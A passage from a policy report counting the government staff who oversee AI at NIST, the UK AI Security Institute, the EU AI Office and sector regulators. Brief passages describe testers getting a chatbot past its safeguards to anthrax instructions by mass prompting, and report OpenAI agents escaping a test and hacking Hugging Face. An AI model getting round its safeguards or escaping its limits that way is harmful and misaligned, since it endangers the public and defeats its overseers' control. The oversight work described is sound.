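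The White House science office publishes both its budget and its staff numbers, so it can be used to test IFP's cost per post. The House Science Committee (2026) gives the office's funding as $8.0 million in both 2025 and 2026, yet the office had 24 FTEs in 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026. Dividing the budget by IFP's cost per post gives 18. The UK institute allows a second, rougher test. ABC News puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, which implies that the institute has roughly $80 million. At IFP's cost per post, that would fund 176 posts, far fewer than the 250 or so people the institute reported in 2025.

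The method underestimates staff numbers in both cases. The science office probably needs little computing power, and British public salaries are lower, so neither result applies directly to CAISSI. Vacancies may also leave CAISSI with fewer staff than the method estimates. The September 2025 survey of the AI safety field put the centre at 10 FTEs, less than half the number $10 million could fund.

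### Double counting

AI specialists often work for one agency while another pays them. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Anyone who combined an old staff list for CAISSI with a new one for the White House would count all three twice, an error of about 14% in an office of 22 people.

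Task forces create the same problem on a larger scale. NIST's interagency testing group draws its members from more than ten agencies, which will normally list them as their own staff too. IFP suggests that CAISSI could borrow staff from partner agencies without repaying their salaries, or sell testing to other agencies. If it sold testing, a customer agency might report the work as its own capacity even though CAISSI's employees did it.

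A simple rule is to count each person once, at the public body whose payroll they are on, regardless of who directs their work or reimburses their salary. Contractors and unpaid guests need a separate line because they are on no public payroll. CAISI may have some, since NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* announced plans for guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations. The US budget raises a similar problem. OMB's *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025), part of the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, separately addresses how to present FTEs that involve transfers or reimbursements between accounts.

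In the invented example below, a weapons laboratory has lent four employees to a testing centre. Both list the same two contractors, who together make up two FTEs, and all members of a joint task force come from the two bodies.

| Body (invented) | FTEs listed | FTEs on another payroll | FTEs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing centre | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Weapons laboratory | 52 | 2 | 50 |
| Joint task force | 12 | 12 | 0 |
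| Contractors, listed once | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 94 | 20 | 76 |

Adding up the three lists gives 94, which is 24% too many. The payroll rule corrects this but puts the four employees on loan in the laboratory's row, which can distort the narrow count. Suppose those four test frontier models for catastrophic risks full time, while their 46 colleagues spend 5% of their time on such work. The laboratory then contributes 6.3 FTEs to the narrow count, but applying 5% to all 50 would give 2.5. Anyone counting should therefore record what staff on loan do as well as who pays them.

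### Whole-agency counts

An agency's total workforce is often easy to find, but it does not show how many staff work on AI. DSIT's staffing data for June 2026 show that the UK privacy regulator had 1,100 people on its payroll, equal to 1,040 FTEs. The data do not separate those who work on AI from those who handle complaints about lost medical records or unwanted marketing calls (DSIT, 2026).

The George Washington University series has this limitation for the whole US government. Its latest edition presents the spending and staff that 77 departments and agencies devoted to writing, administering and enforcing regulations in fiscal years 1960 to 2024, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Highlights of the Regulators’ Budget Report 1960-2024* (2026). An older edition gave a total of 288,409 full-time equivalents (FTEs) under the 2021 budget request. If 0.1% of those FTEs had worked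 mainly on AI oversight, the broad count would have included 288 of them, compared with 2,884 if the share had been 1%. The series doesn't have the data needed to tell which share is closer.

Many of the people in that total do work far removed from AI. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators’ Budget* includes the Coast Guard, immigration enforcement and airport security. The centre's figures for 2017 imply that the Department of Homeland Security employed about half of all the regulators counted. The centre's 2020 chart, *Regulatory Agency Staffing by Fiscal Year*, shows airport security separately because that agency differs from other regulators.

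The list also omits NIST, so its total includes airport screeners but not the government's main testers of frontier models. The series cannot supply *N* for AI, but it is useful for tracking regulation as a whole and for checking that a count has not left out a regulator.

### Giving a range and a date

A range should reflect the kind of source behind it. If officials report "more than 140" staff, 140 is the low end and 150 is a reasonable high end, because they would probably have cited 150 if they had reached it. A staffing plan gives only a high end. A new unit may have filled little more than half of its planned posts; the incubator had filled 43 of 70. The salary assumption alone can change a budget-based estimate by about 30%.

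For CAISSI in the 2026 fiscal year, the budget method gives 19 to 43 funded FTEs. The low end assumes $10 million and high salaries, and the high end assumes $15 million and lower salaries. Without the loan, the range for the following year is 19 to 29 unless Congress provides more money. A useful entry for the centre would be "19 to 43 FTEs funded, fiscal year 2026, estimated from its budget, vacancies not deducted, guest researchers excluded".

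The date of a staff figure should be when the staff were in post, which may be long before publication. The answer about cyber security vacancies was published in 2025, but its numbers belong in a count for 2023. A count works best with one reference date for all bodies and a wider range for any figure much older than that date.

Recent changes can make even a careful count out of date. At the end of July 2026, the EU announced a new team to enforce its AI rules, which Fortune (2026) linked to systemic risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control. Any new recruits should be included in a count dated August but not in one dated June, after checking how many team members were already on the AI Office's payroll.

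## Standards and testing bodies: NIST, the UK institute and the EU AI Office

The September 2025 survey of the AI safety field put the combined staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the US testing centre, now called CAISI, at 135 full-time equivalents. More recent figures are higher, but none of these bodies works only on catastrophic risk. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also has a second group of AI staff who write standards and measure many kinds of AI systems.

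### NIST's two AI groups

NIST divides its AI standards and testing work between the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ITL develops ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, writes guidelines and helps prepare technical standards. CAISI tests frontier models, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A separate programme, Enterprise AI, gives NIST's own staff tools such as coding assistants and meeting transcription. The staff counts for ITL and CAISI exclude the people who run Enterprise AI.

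ITL is building a test of deepfake detectors so that forensic examiners know which tools they can rely on in court. It also produces "zero drafts", which are early texts on subjects such as how to document a dataset. NIST will submit these to the organisations that develop standards. Another ITL project is a cyber security profile that covers threats to companies' AI systems and attacks that AI makes easier. In July 2026 NIST added the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

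NIST's budget gives a rough upper limit for the number of people doing this work. Apart from the testing centre's $10 million, Congress gave the agency $45 million for AI research and measurement in 2026. At IFP's cost per post, that would fund about 99 FTEs, or about 128 if salaries averaged $150,000. The true number is probably lower, because some of the money may pay for equipment, outside research or work in NIST's other laboratories.

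CAISSI's remit is closer to catastrophic risk. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. Some agreements give its staff access to models before and after release, and waive the developer's terms of service so testers can try to break the model's safeguards.

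The centre also tracks how widely foreign AI systems are used and represents the United States against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. Arguing against another country's AI rules is not AI oversight. In March 2026 the centre listed the spread of AI through the US economy first among its five focus areas. Its tests at the time included general tests of mathematics and reasoning, and it had reported on how Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives. A catastrophic-risk share of 100% would therefore be too high for CAISI.

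Its most relevant recent work concerns uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. Researchers can measure uplift by setting novices a task, giving only some of them the model and comparing the results. This matters because a model may contain a great deal of chemical knowledge without making an attack any easier than a textbook would. On 24 November CAISSI asked for public comments by 22 February on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

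A month earlier, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions, which experts chose and evaluators with doctorates reviewed. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same process may produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

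According to Scale, the government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject. The company's researchers are not public staff, so they do not add to the count. Partnerships like this one let a small centre produce more than its headcount suggests, but they can be slow. This benchmark appeared 20 months after the two sides announced their partnership.

NIST's CAISI also wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. The document gives developers voluntary advice on incidents in which AI agents act without authorisation. The table shows how much of each group's output concerns catastrophic risk.

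| Output | NIST group | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guide to measuring uplift | CAISSI | Yes |
| Chemistry benchmark | CAISSI, with Scale AI | Yes |
| Practices for incidents with AI agents | CAISSI, with two security agencies | Yes |
| Tests of mathematics and reasoning | CAISSI | No |
| Reports on political narratives in Chinese models | CAISSI | No |
| Cyber security profile | ITL | In part |
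| Test of deepfake detectors | ITL | No |
| Draft standards on documenting datasets | ITL | No |

On this evidence, ITL adds much more to the broad count than to the narrow one. Its share of the narrow count is not quite zero, because someone working on the cyber security profile may spend some hours on the kind of attack that could shut down a hospital network.

### CAISSI in November 2026

In November 2026 CAISSI's allocation was still $10 million a year, enough for 19 to 29 full-time-equivalent staff and far below IFP's figure of $84 million for a fully equipped centre. Actual staffing is probably near or below the bottom of that range, since ABC News reports departures and NIST's careers page showed no team hiring at the end of September.

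The centre has had no permanent director since July. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. He also runs the rest of NIST, so he should not count as one full-time equivalent at the centre.

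The centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. The first public objections came in June. Senator Ted Budd responded to reports that the centre had been ordered to stop releasing its test findings (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wanted publication to resume, partly because the centre's reports on Chinese models had helped American companies avoid unsafe ones. Congress asked about the matter again in August.

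The halt does not cover everything the centre writes. NIST's page about the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, although the centre may have finished that work before any order took effect. The advice on incidents and the draft on uplift came out in the autumn. The regular release of test results for particular models seems to have stopped. Nobody loses a job because of this, so the count stays the same, but outsiders have a harder time seeing how the testers spend their time and estimating the centre's catastrophic-risk share.

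Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House since the spring. Reuters cited a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, to help run it. The three senior CAISSI officials whom the administration planned to move in October were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House connection was still informal.

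Critics of the change fear that political appointees could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that nonpartisan experts would make such decisions. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

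There is little evidence yet for either prediction. The centre's allocation has not risen, and its test results are unpublished, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed a result.

The leadership has changed again since then. On 20 November DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, reported that Cairncross was leaving. Three days later Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run the cyber office until Kirsten Davies was confirmed to lead it. Clayton already coordinated federal AI policy. If the October plan still applies, some of CAISSI's senior staff now report partly to the head of US intelligence. This report counts them under NIST as long as NIST pays them.

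Other agencies are now responsible for some testing of frontier models. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Counting cyber testers only at CAISSI would miss whoever does that work.

### The UK AI Security Institute

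On the latest figures, the UK's AI Security Institute has more staff than CAISI and the EU AI Office combined. Its last published total, from August 2025, was about 250 staff, of whom about 90 were technical. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff. If its other teams grew at the same rate, the total would be about 280, so 250 to 280 is a reasonable range for 2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees, which probably includes only technical staff.

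IFP's ratio implies that between one in eleven and one in seven of these people are support staff rather than overseers. Without them, the institute would add between about 215 FTEs (if it has 250 people and one in seven is support staff) and about 255 FTEs (if it has 280 people and one in eleven is support staff) to the broad count. Both figures still include policy and strategy specialists, who turn test results into advice for ministers.

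The UK institute receives £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in The New York Times. CAISSI's $10 million is slightly less than an eighth of that. The newspaper also mentions £360 million of government backing, but treating that as an annual budget would overstate the institute's resources more than fivefold. The institute awards grants to outside researchers, who should not be counted as public staff.

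There is no published split between catastrophic risk and other work, but the institute's research areas give some idea of it. Its website names seven as examples. Five of them bear mainly on catastrophic risk:

- cyber misuse
- safeguards, which are meant to stop people misusing models
- alignment, or how reliably models behave as their makers intend
- control, or how people can keep a misaligned model in check
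- autonomy, which includes whether a model can copy itself or evade attempts to control it

The other two, human influence and societal resilience, are more mixed. A study the institute published last year on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions deals with a serious problem, but not with mass harm in the sense used here.

The list does not mention chemical and biological weapons, although The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It also omits some crimes. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement on the institute's remit, includes fraud and child sexual abuse alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and excludes bias.

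The institute probably spends most of its time on catastrophic risk, but the public evidence fits a share of 60% about as well as 90%. With 215 overseers, the difference between those shares is about 65 FTEs, more than twice the highest estimate for all of CAISSI. A published table of the institute's staff by research area would improve the narrow count more than any further work on CAISSI's budget.

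In the anthrax test, the experts used software to send the chatbot thousands of prompts until its safeguards failed. In another test, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest model. The testers pass such findings to the developer, which usually tries to fix the problem. The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot order the developer to fix the problem or to delay a release.

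The institute says that close work with AI companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train and build the leading models. Both accounts may be partly right if companies discuss their safety methods but keep training details secret. The access column of a count should record that the institute's access depends on the companies' consent.

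Some members of Parliament doubt that relying on developers' consent is enough. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments from frontier developers were still sufficient or the government was considering new legal requirements. Such a law could give the existing testers much more power without increasing the number of staff.

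According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, responsibility for the institute is also moving to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The government's website already lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, while the institute's own site still names the old science department, DSIT. Anyone who adds DSIT's staff for one year to the Cabinet Office's for the next could count the institute twice. The Cabinet Office's total for AI staff will also combine the institute's testers, who oversee AI, with officials who only help the civil service adopt it.

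### The EU AI Office

The European Commission reported more than 140 staff for the AI Office in 2026. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported that most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security.

Much of the rest of the Office does not oversee AI. Of the five other units on the Commission's list, one handles regulation and compliance, and the other four mainly help Europe develop and use AI. Those four cover research in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for health and the life sciences, and "AI for societal good", which includes uses such as weather modelling. If the 100 or so people outside the safety unit were spread evenly across the five units, about 20 would work on regulation and compliance, and the broad count would include about 60 of the Office's 140 staff.

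The safety unit's 40 is not the narrow count either, because the unit deals with what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk, which includes mass harm but also serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. An official who examines whether a widely used model treats some groups unfairly could be doing what the Act requires without working on catastrophic risk.

But some relevant people work outside the safety unit. If that unit found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, lawyers in the compliance unit might prepare the order to withdraw it, and their hours would belong in the narrow count. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs. The figure of 40 is a good starting point, but the right number could be higher or lower.

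The Office has much stronger legal powers than CAISSI or the UK institute. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains the powers over general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August 2026. They are meant to escalate:

1. The Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other information from a developer.
2. If that is not enough, or if its panel of scientific experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
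3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

The Office may not have enough people to use these powers. Christoph considers it badly under-resourced. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units.

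Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the EU's law on large online platforms. That team was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition cases. It opened its first proceedings within months but imposed no fines in its first year. So a year without fines from the AI Office would be weak evidence that its staff were not overseeing anyone.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving the EU AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms. The Office could then have to handle cases such as a chatbot giving customers bad advice. If it took on this work without hiring, its narrow count would fall but its broad count would stay the same.

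The Office has recruited slowly. In the autumn of 2025 Transformer reported that it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. In its 2026 reply, the Commission gave a total of just over 140, so the net gain was probably closer to 15 than to 35. The Office had also not yet filled the posts of safety unit head and lead scientific adviser when Transformer reported.

Pay is part of the explanation. The Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. The UK institute pays up to £145,000 (about $195,000) to people below its most senior ranks. Leading AI companies pay far more than either. The Office can hire only EU citizens, while the UK institute accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Hiring in Brussels also takes months, and some candidates accept other work while they wait. At least two of the Office's staff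 moved to the UK institute in 2025, and they could appear in both lists if the lists reflect different dates.

Reports of further hiring disagree. MLex reported 53 planned recruits, while Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, which appears to be machine-written, mentions 40 contract posts and a new total of about 165. That total fits only if the Office started with 125 people, as it had in 2025. Adding 40 to the more recent figure would give at least 180. Until the Commission says how many recruits have started work, 140 to 150 remains the best range for the whole Office.

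### Whether writing standards counts as oversight

Oversight capacity includes staff who set rules for other people's AI. NIST's documents resemble rules but have no legal force of their own. For example, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft, open for comment, for people who test language models, and its stated aim is to encourage voluntary adoption. NIST's advice on incidents with AI agents is aimed more directly at frontier developers, but it is also voluntary, and NIST cannot penalise a company for ignoring either document.

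It is more consistent to include the staff who write these documents in the count and record their lack of legal powers in a separate column. Leaving them out because they lack those powers would also exclude CAISI's testers and the whole UK institute, since developers cooperate with both by choice.

Voluntary documents can also gain force when an authority with legal powers relies on them. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, but the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send more information requests to those that have not signed, such as Meta. The officials who worked on the code therefore influence how frontier developers meet a legal duty.

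The US government has no comparable arrangement for the voluntary safety pact it agreed with leading AI companies in September. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. NIST's guidance may still influence developers that want to avoid accidents or reassure customers, and other agencies can use it when they test AI. But a company that disagrees with the draft on uplift can still release its model.

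Standards work should therefore count if it is an official's main job. But ITL also aims to make the United States dominant in technical standards, and an official who mainly promotes American standards abroad is doing trade policy. NIST does not publish how its staff divide their time between standards work and this promotion, so the 128 FTEs that ITL's budget might fund is only the high end of a range.

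The narrow count includes the hours CAISI's staff spend on the uplift draft, because better measurements could show whether a frontier model makes a chemical or biological attack easier. It excludes the hours ITL's staff spend on documenting datasets, even if that work helps a hospital choose diagnostic software.

Companies employ many of the people who turn drafts into finished standards, and sometimes the employer is a developer that will use the standard. Both totals exclude these people because they are not public staff, even when they write most of the text.

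## Sector, competition and data-protection regulators

Most regulators have legal powers that NIST and the UK AI Security Institute lack, such as the power to recall a car, keep a medical device off the market or order a company to stop using personal data. But they publish little about how many of their staff work on AI, and very little of that work concerns catastrophic risk.

In February 2024, the UK government asked regulators how they were dealing with AI. Its *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists the 13 that replied, including the Bank of England, the schools inspectorate and the nuclear regulator. The government also promised £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. Split equally, that would give each of the 13 about £770,000, enough to employ a few specialists for a year or two.

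Some of the replies give staff numbers, and others report a shortage. The industry body techUK noted that the equality regulator had made clear it lacked the capacity for its new work on AI. *AI regulation in the UK*, a later review of ten regulators by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes some as slower than others to take account of developments in AI.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device centre reviews medical AI, checking, for example, whether software that marks suspected tumours on scans works as well as its maker claims. According to MedTech Dive, the centre had 2,260 staff in 2024 but left the total out of its 2025 report. MedTech Dive also cited a ProPublica estimate that the centre had lost about 22% of its workforce. That would leave about 1,760 people.

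The firings of February 2025 removed FDA staff who worked on AI and digital health, as Fortune (2025) reported, though the agency soon began to rehire people. The director of its AI-focused Digital Health Center of Excellence also left, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*. A headcount does not show this loss of experience, and a former official told MedTech Dive that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training. The same article says the agency gave a company its views on how to analyse the performance of the company's AI, then changed its expectations a year later.

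None of these figures lists AI reviewers separately. If 1% to 5% of the remaining staff work mainly on AI, the centre adds 18 to 88 FTEs to the broad count. This share is a guess, and it is low because many reviewers assess some devices that use AI and others that don't, so they spend less than half their time on AI.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) reported in *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) that it had about three full-time-equivalent staff working on AI medical devices, and forecast about 7.5 within a year. techUK thought even the higher number was very unlikely to keep up with demand. The UK government later said in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* that the MHRA was expanding its AI capacity "within existing resources", which suggests that much of the growth had to come from reassigning staff.

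The MHRA has since received new funding of £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029 for its AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies try out AI medical products under its supervision. At IFP's American cost per post, that would pay for three to four people, and at British salaries perhaps seven. Since the forecast of 7.5 was only a plan, a fair range for the whole agency is 3 to 15 FTEs.

### One device from start to finish

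An invented product shows what these reviewers examine. A company takes a leading chatbot model and builds a tool that listens to a GP's consultation, writes a summary and flags patients who may need an urgent cancer referral. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* explains that some products of this kind may count as medical devices. Under the British rules that the MHRA described in 2024, the tool would go through roughly these steps:

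1. The company states the tool's intended purpose. Helping doctors to spot possible cancer is a medical purpose, so the tool is a medical device. Software that only typed up the conversation might not be.
2. The company works out the risk class, from Class I (lowest) to Class III. Many AI products were in Class I, which needs no independent assessment, and the MHRA planned to move them up.
3. For the higher classes, an outside assessment body checks the company's evidence. It may look at how many patients the tool misses, whether it works equally well for women and men, and whether doctors understand its warnings.
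4. The company registers the tool with the MHRA and starts selling it.
5. The company monitors the tool in use and reports safety incidents. Doctors and patients can also report problems directly to the MHRA. If the chatbot's developer updates the model, the company has to make sure that the tool still does its job.

No one asks at any step whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. They have no reason to under the rules, because the device is the referral tool and its intended purpose has nothing to do with viruses. A reviewer who came across the danger by chance could ask whether it made the referral tool unsafe for patients, but every other product built on the same model would stay on sale.

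The MHRA can manage with so few AI staff because outside bodies do much of the checking before devices are sold. Those bodies' employees are generally not public officials, so neither total includes them. The FDA reviews many devices itself and needs more people for the same market. Comparing the two headcounts would therefore exaggerate how much more scrutiny American devices receive.

### Vehicles

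The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has also shrunk. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* gives 782 FTEs for 2025, 590 for 2026 and 544 in the request for 2027, a fall of 30% in two years. According to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous*, seven people at the agency oversaw the safety of autonomous vehicles before the firings of early 2025, and three of them lost their jobs.

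Other NHTSA staff deal with automated driving when they write safety standards, investigate crashes and defects, and order recalls such as the one that made Tesla update its software in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes that the standards mostly assume a human driver and that NHTSA has finalised only one rule on automated vehicle technologies. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule that would begin with public comments on how to assess automated driving. NHTSA expects it to lead to repeatable tests of how such systems behave.

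The budget request emphasizes removing barriers to automated vehicles, including through faster exemptions from the standards. Staff who decide on exemptions still count as overseers, even if their managers want more approvals, because they judge whether someone else's vehicle may go on the road. The estimate for the agency is 4 to 25 FTEs. The low end is the four remaining specialists. The high end allows for about 20 investigators, engineers and rule-writers who work mainly on automated driving, but that number is a guess.

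A driving system is not general-purpose, so it is not frontier AI. NHTSA's closest work to catastrophic risk is its research on vehicle cyber security, since an attacker who took control of thousands of cars at once could kill many people. Some of that research might belong in the narrow count if it dealt with attackers who use frontier models, but it would probably amount to a fraction of one FTE.

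### Finance

In Britain, the Bank of England checks that banks and insurers are sound, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks at how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share bank supervision. Their staff examine the AI that firms use to lend, trade or detect fraud.

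These regulators mostly oversee AI by examining the firm's controls. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling banks to have each important model checked by people who had not built it, to understand its limits and to keep monitoring it. An examiner asks whether the bank has done this for its credit-scoring model, but would not normally test the model herself. A bank that rents a frontier model from a developer may be unable to tell her much about how it works.

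These agencies together have thousands of employees, but their AI staff are hard to count. The FCA has dozens of data scientists at a data hub in Leeds, many of whom build tools for the FCA and so count as users of AI rather than overseers. The half-time threshold probably excludes most bank examiners as well.

A witness from one regulator told a House of Commons committee that the regulator's AI staff were "not a huge amount of people" but enough for the time being. The chair replied that the regulator had 1,300 employees, more than some government departments, and asked whether enough of them had the right experience to avoid being outwitted by the companies they supervised.

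Financial regulators have a closer link to catastrophic risk than device or car regulators do. An AI-aided attack could stop payments across a country, which is why Claude Mythos worried them in 2026. They also worry that many banks may come to depend on the same few AI suppliers. US banking agencies can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, and the UK Treasury can name a supplier as critical to the financial system, which puts it under direct oversight by the Bank of England and the FCA. If the Treasury named a frontier developer, these regulators could legally require it to provide information. They would mainly check whether its service was reliable and secure enough for banks, and a model could pass that test even if it was very good at helping someone make a weapon.

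### Communications

Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms, post and online safety in the UK, has published one of the larger staff counts. In its AI strategy for 2025–26, it counted more than 100 technology experts in its data and technology teams, about 60 of them in AI.

Not all 60 of Ofcom's AI experts oversee other people's AI. Ofcom was also testing more than a dozen uses of AI in its own work, such as software that finds patterns in consultation responses. One tool, which translates foreign-language broadcasts that people have complained about, freed seven full-time-equivalent staff for other tasks. Those seven may never have worked on AI, and whoever set up the tool was helping Ofcom use AI, not regulate it. If at least half of the 60 experts work mainly on regulation, Ofcom has 30 to 60 experts overseeing AI.

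Ofcom named three main AI risks in its sectors: synthetic media such as sexual deepfakes, the personalisation of what people see online, and security and resilience. Most of its published work deals with the first two. Ofcom staff tested how far common watermarks, which mark an image as made by AI, could be removed (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom was the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Investigators on that case may be dealing with a frontier model, but the narrow count excludes their hours because the case concerns sexualised images.

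Some of this experience would be useful in a frontier emergency. Ofcom has published a paper on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful content, and the UK institute uses the same approach to test whether models will give weapons instructions. Someone who knows how to get past a chatbot's ban on sexual images could fairly quickly learn to test its other safeguards. She would still need a biologist or chemist to judge the answers, and probably a security clearance, so she might be ready to help within three months but not within a week.

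Only Ofcom's work on telecoms networks belongs in the narrow count. After the preview of Claude Mythos, Ofcom worked with the UK institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to tell communications companies what frontier AI meant for their cyber security. It is also preparing for new duties on data centres under a bill before Parliament. Ofcom does not say how many people do this work.

Ofcom, the FCA, the competition authority and the privacy regulator also share research and advice on AI through the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister mentioned the forum's part in building skills at Ofcom and the privacy regulator. The forum's projects use its members' own staff, so listing it separately would count many of those staff twice.

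### Competition and consumer authorities

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer law. Since 2023 it has had an Office of Technology, whose specialists help lawyers decide what to ask technology companies and interpret the answers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a larger data, technology and analytics unit, with several dozen data scientists, engineers and other specialists. Both groups also work on many subjects besides AI, such as online reviews and app stores. Until the agencies publish better figures, reasonable estimates of the staff working mainly on AI are 10 to 30 FTEs at the FTC and 10 to 40 at the CMA.

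Their most useful power for frontier AI is to demand documents. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to examine the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff reported a year later that some investors had gained a share of the developers' revenue and a right to be consulted on certain decisions, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investors' cloud services.

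This is valuable information about who influences a frontier developer and where it gets its computing power, but it reveals very little about what the models can do. An expert who sees a contract for an enormous amount of computing power could guess that a much stronger model is coming, but not whether that model will help an amateur make a nerve agent.

Consumer law can sometimes bring a regulator closer to overseeing safety testing. In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for information, including questions about how it assessed the safety of its products before release. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for help with biological weapons but had never run such a test, the FTC could act against the false claim. It would have a much harder case against a developer that ran no tests and promised none. Confidentiality rules also limit what the FTC may share, so the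 testers at CAISI don't automatically get its files.

Merger reviews leave an additional gap because they apply only when there is a merger. The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate further under merger law, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff at Inflection, another AI developer, as a merger, but cleared it. A developer that grows on its own, without a large partner, may never come up for review. The OpenAI decision also took 15 months, long enough for several generations of frontier models to appear.

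Competition officials could also affect catastrophic risk through how they treat agreements between AI developers. Two developers might agree to delay their next models until they have better safeguards. Agreements between rivals to hold back a product can breach competition law, so the developers may want to know in advance whether the authority would object. An official working on that question would be doing narrow-count work, even if she knew nothing about biology or computer security. The work would take a few lawyers a few weeks, too little to change either total.

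### Data-protection authorities

Privacy regulators examine the personal data that goes into AI and comes out of it. They ask whether a developer had a legal basis for training on people's data, whether people can get false statements about themselves corrected, and how children are protected. If 1% to 3% of the 1,040 FTEs at the UK's Information Commissioner's Office work mainly on AI, the office adds 10 to 31 FTEs to the broad count. France's CNIL started an AI department with five people in 2023. Italy's Garante has fewer than 200 staff for all its work.

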